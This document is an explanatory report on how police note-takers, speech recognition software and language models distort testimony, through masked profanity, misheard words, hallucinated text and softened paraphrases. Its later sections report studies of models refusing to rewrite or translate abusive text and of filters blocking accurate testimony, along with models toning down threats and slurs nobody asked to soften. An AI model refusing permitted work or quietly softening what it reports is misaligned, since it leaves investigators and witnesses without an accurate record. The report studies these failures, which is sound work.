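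The missing questions matter because a detail that a child offers in reply to "Tell me what happened" is stronger evidence than one that an adult first suggested. The investigators, who may well have believed their own notes, attributed only 44% of the details to the right type of question. They tended to attribute answers to open questions when they had come from narrower ones, which made the interviews look better conducted, and the children's accounts more spontaneous, than they were.

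In an experiment by Saul Kassin and colleagues, summarized in CONCEPT Professional Training's *Examining the (In)accuracy of Police Reporting and Interrogation*, American police officers also understated their own part in interrogations. Sixteen experienced officers each investigated a staged theft, questioned two innocent men and wrote a report, while the researchers secretly recorded the sessions. In their reports, the officers often left out that they had confronted the suspect, played up the seriousness of the situation, hinted at leniency or claimed to have evidence that didn't exist. The researchers then gave 96 students a report, a verbatim transcript or an audiotape of one session. Students who read a report thought the officer had applied less pressure than those who read a transcript did, and they were more likely to think the innocent man was guilty. The interrogations were short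 and nothing serious was at stake, so the effect could be larger or smaller in a real case.

In England and Wales, the statements that officers write for witnesses depend even more on notes, because police must record interviews with suspects but usually don't record those with adult witnesses. An older survey reported by The Independent found that officers constantly failed to record witnesses accurately and fabricated information in about a fifth of cases. Lawyers use inaccurate statements to discredit witnesses in court, and some experienced defense barristers, also writing in The Independent, called such statements "probably the single most significant cause of wrongful acquittals". This is only their opinion, but an unusual one for defense lawyers to volunteer, since their clients benefit from the errors.

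How much a statement changes depends partly on who writes it. *When law enforcement interview witnesses and write their statements* (Walsh, Areh and colleagues, 2022) analyzed 30 interviews in which professional investigators from a British agency questioned people who had watched a short video of a crime no more than two hours earlier. The less skilled interviewers got less accurate accounts from the witnesses and then wrote less accurate statements. All of the investigators had taken a refresher course the week before, and twenty of the thirty had at least ten years' experience. Ordinary police work, with tired officers and distressed witnesses, probably produces worse statements.

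### An English suspect and the missing half of his interview

When English police record an interview, most people who work on the case still read a written version. Civilian clerks employed by the police usually prepare it, transcribing some parts and summarizing the rest. Hooke and Knox, in *Preparing Records of Taped Interviews*, report on a trial in six English police forces, where civilians' records were generally more accurate, relevant and complete than those prepared by officers. Using civilians also cut the time an officer spent on each record from 82 minutes to 19.

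Haworth, a former barrister, obtained the recording of one such interview and compared it with the official record. Police had gone to a man's home after a phone call from his ex-wife and arrested him on suspicion of affray, an offense that involves using or threatening violence. The interview lasted 15 minutes, but the clerk transcribed only seven minutes of it.

The missing parts included the man's own version of events. He complained that the officers already knew he was all right, that he had told them to "fuck off and leave me alone", and that they had left and then come back. He wanted to know why. The clerk instead wrote that the police had attended because of his ex-wife's call and "their subsequent concern for him". Nobody had mentioned concern in that part of the interview, so the clerk had added a kind motive for the police. The clerk had also removed swearing that might have counted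 against the suspect and a complaint that might have helped him.

In another part of the interview, an officer asked the suspect what he was going to do with a knife. After nearly three seconds he answered, "Sweet sod all actually." The officer repeated "Sod all?" and asked why he had been carrying it. The clerk left out the pause and the officer's mild swearing but kept the suspect's. On paper the suspect sounds more confrontational than on the tape, and the officer sounds more polite. Prosecutors rely on these records when they decide whether to charge someone. If the case reaches trial, a police witness normally reads the officer's part aloud and the prosecutor reads the suspect's, with whatever emphasis they choose.

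Haworth also talked to clerks at a different police force. They had received no training in how to represent speech, so each had worked out their own method. "Everybody does things differently!" one of them explained. If a suspect said nothing, one would write "no audible reply" and another "no response", while a third used "defendant remained silent" or "defendant refuses to reply". Those phrases describe quite different behavior. English courts can hold it against defendants if they did not tell the police something they later rely on at trial, so a clerk who writes "refuses" has added a small piece of evidence for the prosecution.

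A later paper by Haworth and others, *For the Record*, reviews linguists' studies of courtroom transcripts, covert recordings and interpreted interviews, and reports that all the studies found serious problems. Linguists may be more likely to study transcripts they already suspect are flawed, so this doesn't mean that every official transcript is bad, but it makes human records hard to defend as a gold standard.

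### One person's habit and one tool's setting

People also soften testimony, sharpen it and make things up, so critics of AI tools need evidence that the tools do this more often or make worse errors. Direct comparisons are scarce, but Greta Esposito, a PhD student at Lancaster University, made a small one and described the preliminary findings for CREST, a British center for security research. Esposito took the transcripts of two police interviews interpreted between English and Italian and ran the speakers' words through Google Translate.

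Both the interpreters and the software made errors that mattered. When an officer asked, "So, what did she say about Amanda?", the interpreter changed it to "Did she say anything about Amanda?", which removed the assumption that she had said something. Elsewhere a speaker said, "it could have been me, like the murder could have happened to me." Google Translate put the first part into Italian that Esposito translates back as "I could have done it," making someone who was afraid they could have been the victim sound like a possible killer. The software's error is much more alarming, but two interviews and a few examples are too little evidence to show which is more accurate overall.

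The stronger argument against the tools is that they can repeat the same error across officers and police forces. Suppose a force takes 1,000 statements a year that include a threat, and 20 officers write 50 each. If two of the officers habitually tone threats down, 100 statements will be too mild. Software that softened a random tenth of the statements would soften the same number. But if the software always masks a particular word, it will mask it in every statement that contains it, whichever officer took the statement, and in every other force that uses the same product with the same setting.

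Repeated errors are also harder to notice by comparing documents. If Lucía's sister had heard the threat too and given her statement to a different officer, one officer might have written "I'll kill you" and the other "he warned her". A prosecutor who read both would have a reason to ask what the neighbor actually said. If the same tool had produced both statements and softened the threat in the same way, they would appear to corroborate each other.

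People and software do differ in this way, but human errors also follow patterns. All 27 of the Philadelphia court reporters did not transcribe African American English accurately enough, and their accuracy did not differ significantly by race, gender, education or years on the job. A defendant who speaks that dialect could not have avoided the problem by getting a more experienced reporter. The Israeli investigators' errors also tended to make their questions look more open than they were. People with the same training and assumptions can repeat an error across thousands of files without any software.

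A repeated software error is easier to correct than a repeated human one. Once someone finds a bad setting, an administrator can change it for everyone in an afternoon, whereas a court would have to retrain its reporters one by one, and the training might not last. Changing the setting does not correct the statements already on file. Someone has to correct those from the source recordings, as Jones did with Jeantel's deposition and Haworth did with the affray interview, but most English witness statements have no recording.

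## What speech recognition masks, mishears and invents

Speech recognition products turn audio into text in stages, and a word can disappear or change at any of them. Many products begin with a voice activity detector, a program that estimates which parts of the audio contain speech and may discard the rest. A recognition model then converts the speech into unformatted text. A formatting stage adds capitals and punctuation and writes numbers as digits, so "nine hundred dollars" becomes "$900". In some products, a language model then tidies the result.

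A word missing from Lucía's transcript may still be somewhere in the software's output if it was masked, but if the detector discarded it, it remains only in the source recording.

### Words the software recognized and hid

Software usually masks profanity during formatting, after it has recognized the word. Microsoft's *Display text format*, which covers Azure's speech service, lists the profanity filter alongside capitalization and punctuation. In *Changing ProfanityFilter Settings in Disconnected Azure Speech Containers*, tomoe (2026) posted a log from an offline copy of the same software. It shows that the software wrote numbers as digits before it reached a step called "ProfanityMasking". On a live screen, the unmasked word can appear briefly before asterisks replace it, according to AssemblyAI's *Filter profanity from transcripts*.

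Deepgram's *Profanity filtering* includes the output from a test recording full of swearing. Each masked word appears as a row of asterisks with a start time, an end time and a confidence score, which is 99.7% for one word. An officer could use the times to find and hear each masked word, but only if the police product displays those times. Azure's filter leaves some of the output unmasked, including the word-by-word results, so a developer using Azure could show the original word next to the masked one.

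Microsoft reserves the right to "mask or remove any word that is deemed inappropriate", and Azure does not return such words even when the customer has turned the filter off. A court that needs a verbatim record therefore can't rely on that setting alone.

According to Google Cloud's *Enable profanity filtering*, its filter stays off unless a developer turns it on. Deepgram's filter is also off by default, as is AssemblyAI's for live transcription. Customers of DeepL Voice, which transcribes and translates speech, can't choose whether profanity is filtered.

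| Service | Default | What the reader sees when the filter is on | Can the customer turn it off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure | On | Asterisks | Yes, but Microsoft may still withhold words |
| Google Cloud | Off | First letter, then asterisks | Yes |
| Deepgram | Off | Asterisks | Yes |
| AssemblyAI, live transcription | Off | First letter, then asterisks | Yes |
| DeepL Voice | On | Asterisks | No |

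DeepL Voice masks profanity in both the transcript and the translation, and sometimes masks the words next to it. In "te mato, puta sudaca", that could hide the threat ("te mato", "I'll kill you") and the slur ("sudaca") on either side of *puta*. DeepL expects this problem mostly in Japanese, Chinese and Thai, which don't put spaces between words, so the risk is lower for a Spanish speaker than for a Thai speaker reporting the same threat.

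A police department may also be unable to turn masking off. Azure masks by default unless each request turns masking off, so a department that buys a finished product built on Azure depends on the developer to have done this. tomoe had tried to turn masking off for the whole offline system because changing the program that sent it audio was difficult, but a Microsoft support moderator replied that no system-wide setting exists.

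Microsoft (2026) announced in May that the profanity filter for live captions in Teams, its meeting software, would be off by default instead of on. Its reasons were accuracy, accessibility and regulation, including in the EU. The change started in June, and Microsoft later extended the rollout for US government customers to the end of August. Anyone who had already chosen a setting keeps it, so two people in the same disciplinary meeting could see different captions.

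Filters also mask harmless words. Julian complained in *Azure AI Speech content filter* that Azure was hiding the German word *dick*, which means "fat" or "thick", even with the language set to German. If a German witness described an attacker as *dick*, the witness would appear to have sworn, and the police would lose part of the description.

Software can also mistake an ordinary word for a swear word and then mask it. DeepL warns that this happens with names and technical terms. *'Beach' to 'Bitch' (2022)* examined automatic transcripts of children's videos from Google's and Amazon's systems and found highly inappropriate words in nearly one in ten. The words were largely absent from the audio, though Amazon's system often gave them high confidence scores. A reader who sees "bitch" in a story about the seaside can work out what happened, but if a filter replaces the word with asterisks,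 the reader may conclude that somebody was abusive.

### A question that became a statement

When the software recognizes the wrong word, the right one may not appear anywhere in its output. In *U.S. v. Smith*, on which Judge Berg ruled on June 15, 2026, the software transcribed "Do I need to have an attorney here?" with "But" instead of "Do" and without the question mark. The missing question mark usually doesn't count as an error, because the standard scoring ignores punctuation.

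Nothing in the false version would have made a reader suspicious. According to eDiscovery Today, the detectives had given Smith a printed copy of his rights during the interview and had him initial each one, so a remark about needing an attorney would have seemed natural. The government gave the transcript to both the defense and the court.

Speech recognition tends to produce plausible mistakes because the software calculates the most probable sequence of words to fit the sounds, as Harrington explained to a House of Lords committee in *Written evidence (POL0002)*. If a speaker breaks off in the middle of a word, the software may complete it. One person said "He does a cooki- he does cooking now," and the transcript read "He does a cookie. He is cooking now."

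Harrington, Wormald and Buckley, in *Automatic transcription in policing contexts*, measured how often this happens. They used CrisperWhisper, a modified version of OpenAI's widely used Whisper model, to transcribe recordings of up to five minutes each from 13 young men from Bradford and Leicester who speak Punjabi English. The overall error rate was 10.3%. About 60% of the errors replaced one word with another, and 32.4% of those replacements changed the meaning but still made sense in context.

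Multiplying those figures gives about two such errors per hundred words, or 30 in a ten-minute account of 1,500 words. Most would probably be harmless, but nobody can tell which ones matter without the audio. The error rate itself isn't bad by human standards. The Philadelphia court reporters got 17% of words wrong in African American English, though with different speakers and a different method.

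A person checking the transcript may not catch its errors. In another York experiment, participants were asked to correct an automatic transcript. One speaker had said "But yeah, no", and the software wrote "Yeah I know", turning a denial into an acknowledgment. Only 40% of the participants corrected it. Harrington attributes such failures to priming, in which people hear the words they have read because they expect to hear them. A checker who writes down the important sentences before looking at the transcript would avoid this, but the software would then save less time.

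### Accents, noise and whispering

Harrington has found that features of West Yorkshire English often lead to errors. The software turned "it's a bit cut and chop with staff" into "it's bitter cutting chocolate stuff", which is at least recognizable as an error. The speaker's voice also affects accuracy. Whisper had an error rate of 30% for one man who mumbled.

Background noise produces stranger errors. In a recording from a noisy pub, one commercial system turned "onion bhaji" into "Nicki Minaj" and another turned "dragon curry" into "drug coverage", an error that could matter in a drugs investigation. When people talk over each other, the software sometimes leaves out speech that a human listener can easily hear. Several English and Welsh police forces are nevertheless exploring automatic transcripts of emergency calls and body-camera footage, in which an important speaker may be shouting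 from across a room.

People who report abuse sometimes whisper because the abuser is nearby. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven current systems in October and November 2026 on messages that one speaker read aloud or whispered. In a quiet room, Zoom's system had an error rate of 7.4% and OpenAI's GPT-Live-Transcribe had one of 7.3%. On whispered messages, Zoom's rate rose to 34.7%, mostly because its system left words out, while OpenAI's rose to 8.8%. Zoom's system and two AssemblyAI models omitted 26–28% of the whispered words, while seven other systems omitted at most 3%.

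Mansoor and colleagues tested 16 messages whispered by one person, which is a small sample, but they also used recordings of 107 other speakers. Four systems lost between 7% and 31% of the whispered words, and six lost less than 2%. A police department could therefore avoid most of this problem by choosing a different product, but it could not tell which one from the error rates for ordinary speech. The 107 speakers read from a script, and crying or panic may cause other errors.

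The language setting could matter even more in Lucía's case. Suppose she speaks English to the officer but quotes the threat in Spanish, and the officer's software is set to English. Mansoor and colleagues built 400 recordings by joining clips in two languages. With only English selected, Deepgram, Google's Gemini and a copy of Whisper running on the researchers' own server lost the non-English part in 86–99% of the recordings. Selecting both languages cut this to 33–46%. Three other systems lost it in at most 20% of recordings, even with only English selected.

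The joined clips switch languages between sentences, whereas real speakers often switch mid-sentence. Still, a transcript that renders Lucía's English account well but drops the single Spanish sentence would omit the crime.

A Gemini setting that removes fillers, repetition and self-corrections had the lowest error rate in the quiet room, 3.9%. Gemini's default setting, which keeps them, scored 6.9%. Mansoor and colleagues compared both transcripts with the script, because someone dictating an email wants the intended message without the stumbles. But if a witness says "he pushed me, no, he punched me", the correction is part of the testimony, and a defense lawyer will want to ask about it. A department that chose software by this ranking could pick the setting that deletes the most of what witnesses say.

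### Sentences that nobody spoke

*Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known study of invented text, though it is now mostly of historical interest. It used 13,140 short recordings, nearly 40 hours of audio, of people describing pictures, retelling fairy tales and talking about their lives. Some of the speakers had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. In spring 2023 the researchers ran every recording through Whisper twice. Invented text tended to change from one run to the next, so they looked for differences between the two transcripts and checked those by hand.

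Koenecke and colleagues found hallucinations in about 1.4% of the Whisper transcriptions they studied, and 38% of those hallucinations were harmful in some way. When one speaker was trying to describe a boy taking an umbrella, Whisper transcribed that part correctly but added several garbled sentences, including one that said he "killed a number of people". The researchers classified 19% of the hallucinations, about 60 in some 26,000 transcriptions, as "perpetuation of violence". That category also includes sexual innuendo and demographic stereotypes, so the share that described physical violence was smaller.

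Hallucinations were more common for speakers with aphasia (1.7%) than for speakers without it (1.2%), and more likely in recordings with longer pauses. A frightened witness may also pause a lot, although the study didn't test this.

Whisper had improved by December 2023, when Koenecke and colleagues retested the 187 affected recordings and found hallucinations in the transcripts of only 12. Software from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two smaller companies produced none on the same recordings, and the researchers concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI. But the comparison favored the competitors, because the researchers had chosen recordings on which Whisper had failed, and another company's software could have failed on different ones.

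Later work has found hallucinations in other companies' models. *HALAS* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2026) tested four versions of Whisper and three Nvidia models on recordings of earnings calls. Professional annotators listened to each clip and marked any text with no basis in the sound. Each of the seven models hallucinated on between 21% and 44% of the clips. Those rates are far higher than a user would normally see, because Barański and colleagues picked the clips on which the models disagreed most. A language model then graded the severity of the hallucinations, and rated more than a quarter of each model's as seriously distorting the meaning.

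The most frequent inventions were short, ordinary words and phrases such as "you", "okay", "thank you" and "yeah". An extra "yeah" does no harm in the transcript of an earnings call, but if a police officer asks "Did you hit her?" and the suspect says nothing, an invented "yeah" makes the transcript show a confession.

Speech recognition systems are particularly prone to inventing text from silence and background noise. Whisper's large-v3 model produced text for 40.3% of the recordings without speech in one earlier test, according to *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection (2026)*. Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, measured a rate of 86.88% for the same model on their own test set, and reduced it to 27.33% by adjusting the model's internal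 activity. The correct output was always blank in both tests, so the difference between 40.3% and 86.88% probably reflects which sounds they used. Three newer systems, including Qwen3-ASR, wrote text for 25–29% of noise recordings in *Whisper-Aware LLM (2026)*, compared with 4.5% for the system that the paper proposes.

Changing vendors may not remove the fault, because some developers train their models on Whisper's transcripts. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination (2026)* gives Distil-Whisper and the Japanese Kotoba-Whisper as examples and argues that a defect in Whisper can therefore spread to other products.

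A voice activity detector can remove silence before the model adds words to it, but it can also mistake quiet speech for silence. When Mansoor and colleagues used one to discard audio before it reached Whisper, the error rate on whispered messages rose from 10.1% to 51.4%. A detector adjusted to stop the software inventing threats may also remove real ones that a victim whispers, so the setting needs testing on quiet speech as well as on silence.

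### Corrections made without the audio

Developers increasingly send transcripts to a language model to fix recognition errors. The model may not receive the audio, and then it can only judge whether the text looks right. Kudryavtsev, Borodin and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of this in *Text-Only LLM Correctors Break Correct Transcripts* by having Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older Google model, transcribe recordings and then correct its own drafts, either with or without the audio.

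Without the audio, the model introduced an error into 13–32% of the drafts that had been correct, depending on the set of recordings, compared with 1–3% when it had the audio. In one medical dictation, it changed "loss of hair" to "loss of hearing". In another test, Whisper had misspelled *oxiconazole*, an antifungal drug, as "oxyconosol", and Gemini changed this to "oxycontin", an opioid, which a nurse would be less likely to question than the misspelling.

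The word error rate conceals most of this because it combines the repairs with the damage:

Improvement in WER = (words repaired − words damaged + insertions removed) / words actually spoken

If a model fixes ten errors and introduces ten others, the error rate doesn't change, although the new errors may be worse. On the medical recordings, correction without the audio appeared to lower the error rate by 0.88 percentage points, which could be chance. The same process introduced errors into 12.8% of the drafts that were already correct.

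Some of those breaks were only spelling changes, and the two conditions differed in the model's instructions as well as in whether it had the audio. The text-only instructions were stricter, though, and told the model to leave anything doubtful unchanged. Kudryavtsev and colleagues also tested Voxtral, which rarely edits, and it did not show the same pattern. Even with the audio, an OpenAI model broke 21% of the correct transcripts in one of the three sets and 31% in another.

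Rare words may be at the greatest risk. Kudryavtsev and colleagues found that Gemini's text-only corrections reduced the share of specialist terms transcribed correctly from 69.0% to 66.1% on synthetic Russian recordings about science. Slurs, nicknames and street names can be just as rare. A model correcting Lucía's statement could plausibly replace *sudaca* with *sudada*, which means "sweaty" and differs by one letter. The study did not test slurs, so how often this would happen is unknown.

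Stopping the model from rewriting everything can limit the damage. The system in *Fewer Hallucinations, More Verification (2025)* looks for signs of an error before it allows a correction, then verifies the answer. This should leave more correct sentences alone. It would do little for a case like *Smith*, because "But I need to have an attorney here" is a normal English sentence, and only the recording shows that the transcript is wrong.

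## How language models tone down, refuse or mistranslate abusive text

A language model that paraphrases, summarizes or translates a transcript has to reword it, so it can soften a threat that the speech recognition software transcribed perfectly. When a model corrects a transcript, it can leave most of the words as they are.

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a large amount of text, some of it abusive. People or other models then rate its answers, and the developer adjusts it to produce more answers like the highly rated ones. Raters tend to mark down slurs and insults, so the model becomes more polite. This is sensible when a customer asks a chatbot about a refund, but the politeness may carry over to tasks in which the model should report what somebody else said.

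### Paraphrases that nobody asked to soften

In *What's Taboo for You?*, Ferrara, Picascia and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model softens text when nobody has asked for milder language. They collected 599 expressions from dictionaries of slang and offensive English, with an emphasis on racist, homophobic, transphobic and misogynistic slurs, and found up to 45 real sentences on the web for each. They gave the 23,347 sentences to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from July 2024, three times each, with only the instruction "Paraphrase the following sentence". The model refused 232 of the 70,041 requests, or about one in 300.

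Ten native English speakers who taught or researched linguistics then rated a sample of originals and paraphrases on a four-level scale: formal or polite (1), informal (2), derogatory (3) and taboo (4). Two of them rated each sentence independently, without knowing whether it was an original or a paraphrase. For the originals at each level, Ferrara and colleagues calculated the average shift:

Δc = Σ (p − c) / n

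Here *c* is the level of the original, *p* is the level of its paraphrase and *n* is the number of paraphrases of originals at that level. If three taboo sentences had paraphrases rated 4, 2 and 2, the shift would be (0 − 2 − 2) / 3, or about −1.3.

| Level of the original | Average shift | Paraphrases that stayed at that level |
|---|---|---|
| Formal or polite (1) | +0.16 | 87.1% |
| Informal (2) | −0.38 | 51.8% |
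| Derogatory (3) | −0.87 | 37.9% |
| Taboo (4) | −1.7 | 15.6% |

The model softened the most offensive sentences the most. Just over half of the taboo sentences dropped two levels, to informal. One original opened with "Hey" and a homophobic slur, and its three paraphrases opened with "Hello, individual", "Hey, individual" and "Hey there". The first two are odd enough to make a reader suspicious, but the third looks like something a person would write.

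Taboo sentences can't move up the scale, so inconsistent ratings alone would produce some downward shift among these sentences. But they can't explain the whole result. If rating errors were the only cause, about as many sentences would have moved up the scale as down, and a statistical test strongly rejected that.

People might also soften these sentences when paraphrasing them, because a paraphrase has to change some words and most synonyms for a slur are either other slurs or neutral terms. Ferrara and colleagues had no human paraphrases for comparison. Their scale also measures how offensive the language is, not how threatening it is. "I will kill you" contains no slur or swear word, so a rater could reasonably place it near the bottom of the scale. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how models would paraphrase insults such as *puta* and *sudaca* than about threats such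 as *te mato*.

The researchers also tried to automate the ratings, with poor results. Of six small open models, the best agreed with the experts on only 52% of sentences. Three of the six often rated the original and its paraphrase at the same level, so anyone using them to check another model's work would miss much of the softening. Simpler classifiers trained on the experts' ratings reached at most 55%.

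GPT-4o-mini is now more than two years old, and no published study appears to have repeated the experiment on 2026 models. Newer models may preserve offensive wording better, but this can't be assumed without testing.

### Less anger in the news

Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, tested the summary features built into Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity's Comet. In February and March 2026, they opened 13,777 political news articles from 15 American outlets in each browser and saved the 41,331 default summaries. They used another language model to rate the anger and fear in each article and summary.

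The browsers toned down the anger in 56.1% of the articles that expressed it, but introduced anger into the summaries of only 2.3% of the articles that didn't. The gap was much smaller for fear, which they reduced in 21.2% of the articles that expressed it and introduced into the summaries of 11.7% of those that didn't.

| Browser | Anger reduced | Fear reduced | Fear introduced |
|---|---|---|---|
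| Edge | 73% | 27% | 6% |
| Chrome | 53% | 20% | 15% |
| Comet | 42% | 17% | 14% |

The percentages for reducing and introducing an emotion describe different groups of articles, so subtracting one from the other would be misleading. The model's ratings also didn't always match people's. On a sample of 25 articles and their 75 summaries, they agreed 80% of the time about anger and only 74% about fear. Rating errors may explain some of the apparent changes in fear, but they would not easily explain the large imbalance for anger.

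Summaries can make events sound more frightening without adding anything false. Xia and colleagues read 70 articles for which all three browsers' summaries had introduced fear, and found that the summaries usually stated a criticism or threat more directly and dropped the hedges around it. One article reported that a fire was under control before explaining how it had started, but the summaries put the outbreak first. If Lucía says, "He's gone to work, so I'm all right now, but this morning he said he'd kill me," a summary that reports only the threat could suggest that she is in immediate danger.

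Crime news is the closest of the study's 19 topics to police work. The browsers added fear to 18% of the crime articles that had none and reduced it in 17% of those that had some, a difference that is not statistically significant. But they were significantly more likely to make a negative article neutral if it was about crime than if it was in the miscellaneous category.

On average, the article fully supported 82.8% of a summary's sentences and contradicted 2.5%, while the remaining 14.7% could not be verified from the article. A person then read 880 sentences from 90 summaries to see what the errors were. Eleven of the 19 contradictions attributed something to the wrong person or source, often because the summary had merged what two people said. Such an error could be serious in a police file. Suppose Lucía reports a death threat and her sister, who was in another room, reports only shouting.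 A summary saying that both women heard shouting and a death threat would wrongly make the sister a witness to the threat.

Only nine of the 880 sentences contained a claim with no basis in the article. But each was in a different summary, so one summary in ten included a made-up claim.

### Praise toned down and events played up

Models also tone down praise. *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan et al., 2025) tested four small or older models on summarizing 1,000 Amazon electronics reviews and 1,000 NPR and CNN interviews. The researchers used GPT-4o-mini to label each original and summary as positive, neutral or negative, then counted how often a summary's label differed from its original's.

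For the reviews, the most common change was from positive to neutral, which happened in 6.2–7.4% of the summaries by three of the models and 21.2% of those by the fourth, Microsoft's Phi-3-mini. Changes from negative to neutral happened in 2.8–6.9%. These are shares of all the summaries, so the difference may partly reflect how many of the reviews were positive.

Between 8.9% and 13.1% of the interview summaries turned a negative interview neutral, and between 7.3% and 8.6% turned a neutral one negative. Complete reversals were very rare, and no model turned more than 0.7% of the interviews from negative to positive.

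Some summaries also gave too much weight to the beginning of the interview. By Alessa and colleagues' measure, 4.0–6.1% of the interview summaries were noticeably closer to the first third of the interview than to the middle. If a witness talks about parking and noise for ten minutes before mentioning a threat, such a summary could give the threat too little weight.

AI summaries can be more dramatic than human ones. *Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) analyzed 15,499 one-sentence summaries of BBC articles from 27 systems, including older versions of GPT-4 and Claude. The paper called a summary "framed" if it steered the reader toward one interpretation, such as through a loaded word or a selective omission. The human summary of one article described a study that had found donkey, water buffalo and goat meat on sale as burgers and sausages in South Africa. An AI summary of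 the same article began with the country being "hit by a growing scandal".

The larger models often framed the news more than the human writers did. For example, people framed about 31% of the health and science stories, and many of the larger models framed more. Three language models did most of the labeling, and they agreed well, but far from perfectly, with an expert on 320 summaries.

Pastorino and Moosavi point out that the usual tests of a summary's accuracy miss framing, because a framed summary can still be consistent with all the facts. A fact-checking tool would probably pass the summary of Lucía's account, "Neighbor told her not to contact police and was verbally aggressive", because both halves are true.

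### Why models soften text

These results fit three explanations, which have different amounts of evidence behind them.

Models may soften abusive text because their training rewards polite and harmless answers. Ferrara and colleagues suggest this explanation, but they tested a single finished model. Confirming it would require comparing the same model before and after that training. There is better evidence that training affects refusals. *Translate, then Detect* (2025), a study from Meta, compared a safety-trained model with a copy that had received further training in translation. The copy refused to translate toxic text less often in every language tested.

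A learned neutral style explains why a model would tone down a glowing review of a pair of headphones better than harmlessness training does, since praise isn't harmful. In the browser study, 72.7% of the articles written in a personal tone received more impersonal summaries, while only 1.7% of the other articles received more personal ones. Xia and colleagues think this probably comes from the impersonal, factual style that language models generally adopt. Edge usually introduced its summaries as "clear" and "concise", but in 3.5% of cases it wrote "neutral" instead of "concise". That could reflect a hidden instruction from Microsoft or a habit from training. The researchers could observe only the browsers' output, and they say they can't determine the mechanism.

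The third explanation is that shortening a text removes quotations first. A writer can't shorten a quotation much without turning it into a paraphrase. "If you call the police I'll kill you, you fucking *sudaca*" takes eleven words, while "he threatened her" takes three, so pressure to be brief favors the paraphrase. This is plausible, but none of these studies measured how many quotations were kept, so it is also an inference.

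Shortening can't be the only cause of the softening. GPT-4o-mini softened text when paraphrasing it, and paraphrases don't have to be shorter than the original. Edge toned down anger far more often than Comet did when summarizing the same articles, so the choice of product also matters.

### From news to testimony

None of these experiments used witness statements, which could give better or worse results. Journalists usually remove most of the swearing from an article before a browser summarizes it. A witness's account of abuse can contain a lot of swearing, and in the paraphrasing experiment the most offensive sentences changed the most. Testimony is also personal, so an impersonal style could remove more from it than from a report on a budget vote.

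A summarizer may be more likely to keep a threat in a witness statement than anger in a news article, because the threat is often the main event, whereas the anger may come from a columnist's adjectives. Police products also give the model their own instructions, which could tell it to preserve quotations or could make the toning down worse by asking for a professional tone. With social care notes, which are closer to testimony than news is, researchers have found that one model described women's needs in milder terms than men's.

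News summaries also serve a different purpose from summaries of evidence. Xia and colleagues note that less angry news might reduce hostility between political parties and make people less likely to avoid the news. They also warn that emotional language can help readers judge how urgent or important something is. Someone skimming the headlines may reasonably accept losing some of that information in exchange for a calmer morning, but a prosecutor needs it to decide whether a threat was serious.

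Three browsers toned down 56% of angry articles, but a police force's own tool may soften angry statements at a different rate. A summary may also change the tone of an interview even when nobody has asked for a different one.

### Refusals and content filters

Models learn in training to refuse certain requests, while a content filter scores text in each of its categories and blocks the text if any score is too high. A filter on the model's answer could block a summary for accurately quoting a threat.

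Models can refuse even when the user wants to make abusive text less abusive. Im, Yuan and Färber (2026), in *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, asked nine models to rewrite hate speech without the hatred. The models refused more often when the original was more toxic, or when it attacked people for their nationality, religion or political ideology. *Sudaca* is an insult based on where someone comes from, so models could be more likely to refuse to work on Lucía's statement than on one that contains only ordinary swearing. Some developers' written rules now make an exception for reworking text that the user supplies, but models don't necessarily follow those rules.

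Filters make related mistakes. Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2025), in *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, tested five filtering services, including ones from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, on online comments, tweets and the plots of films and television shows. They looked only at acceptable text that the services should have let through, and calculated a ratio for each of nine groups of people:

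Suppression = wrongly flagged share of text about the group / wrongly flagged share of all text

If a service wrongly flagged 2% of all acceptable text and 3% of acceptable text about disabled people, the ratio would be 1.5. A ratio above 1 means the service wrongly flags text about that group more often than average.

Proebsting and colleagues found that text about seven of the nine groups, all except straight people and Christians, was more likely to trigger a false alarm, with slight variation between services. The services tended to follow stereotypes, flagging text about disability as related to self-harm, text about gay people as sexual, and text about non-Christians as violent or hateful. A harassment complaint often has to name the group, because the complainant is saying that they were abused for belonging to it.

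Even without these false alarms, a filter could block a great deal of testimony. If it flags "he said he'd fucking kill me" as violent, it has classified the sentence correctly, and a company testing the filter would count that as a success. But an officer trying to summarize the statement would lose the evidence.

Measured refusal rates for translating ordinary text are low. In *MultiSlav*, Kot, Koszowski and colleagues (2025) translated 997 general-interest sentences in every direction among English and four Slavic languages, for a total of 19,940 translations per system. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 returned nothing for 109 of them (0.55%), and Google's PaLM-2 returned nothing for 23 (0.12%). All the missing translations involved subjects such as racial stereotyping, sex, killing, drugs or explosives. Both models date from March 2024 or earlier, so the rates are mainly of historical interest.

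Newer systems are still worth checking for filters that treat the same sentence differently depending on the target language. One model translated "When the official arrived, the apartment exploded" from English into Polish, but its filter blocked the sentence's translation into Czech. If a Polish and a Czech witness to the same explosion both needed a translation of a police document, only one might get it. An officer who had tested the tool only in Polish would not have known about the problem. Google Translate, a dedicated translation service, did not skip any of the controversial sentences and was almost as accurate overall as the language models.

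The rates should be higher for text that is actually abusive, and *Translate, then Detect* examined this in 17 languages. The researchers compared the original model with the translation-trained version and had people check a sample of the original's apparent refusals in five languages. The translation-trained version had produced a valid translation in every sampled case. The check didn't measure whether the translations were softened, and a valid translation can be.

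There is little evidence about how much this affects lawyers and investigators. Meritt (2024), in *Streamlining sensitive content review*, warns that default safety filters can block explicit testimony even in a personal injury case, for example when a spouse claims for "loss of consortium" (the loss of companionship and sexual relations). Meritt also describes a race discrimination case with a $20 million verdict, and says that language models would normally have blocked the hate speech in it. But Meritt gives no figures, and wrote the post more than two years ago for CaseMark, which sells lawyers a summarization tool without those filters.

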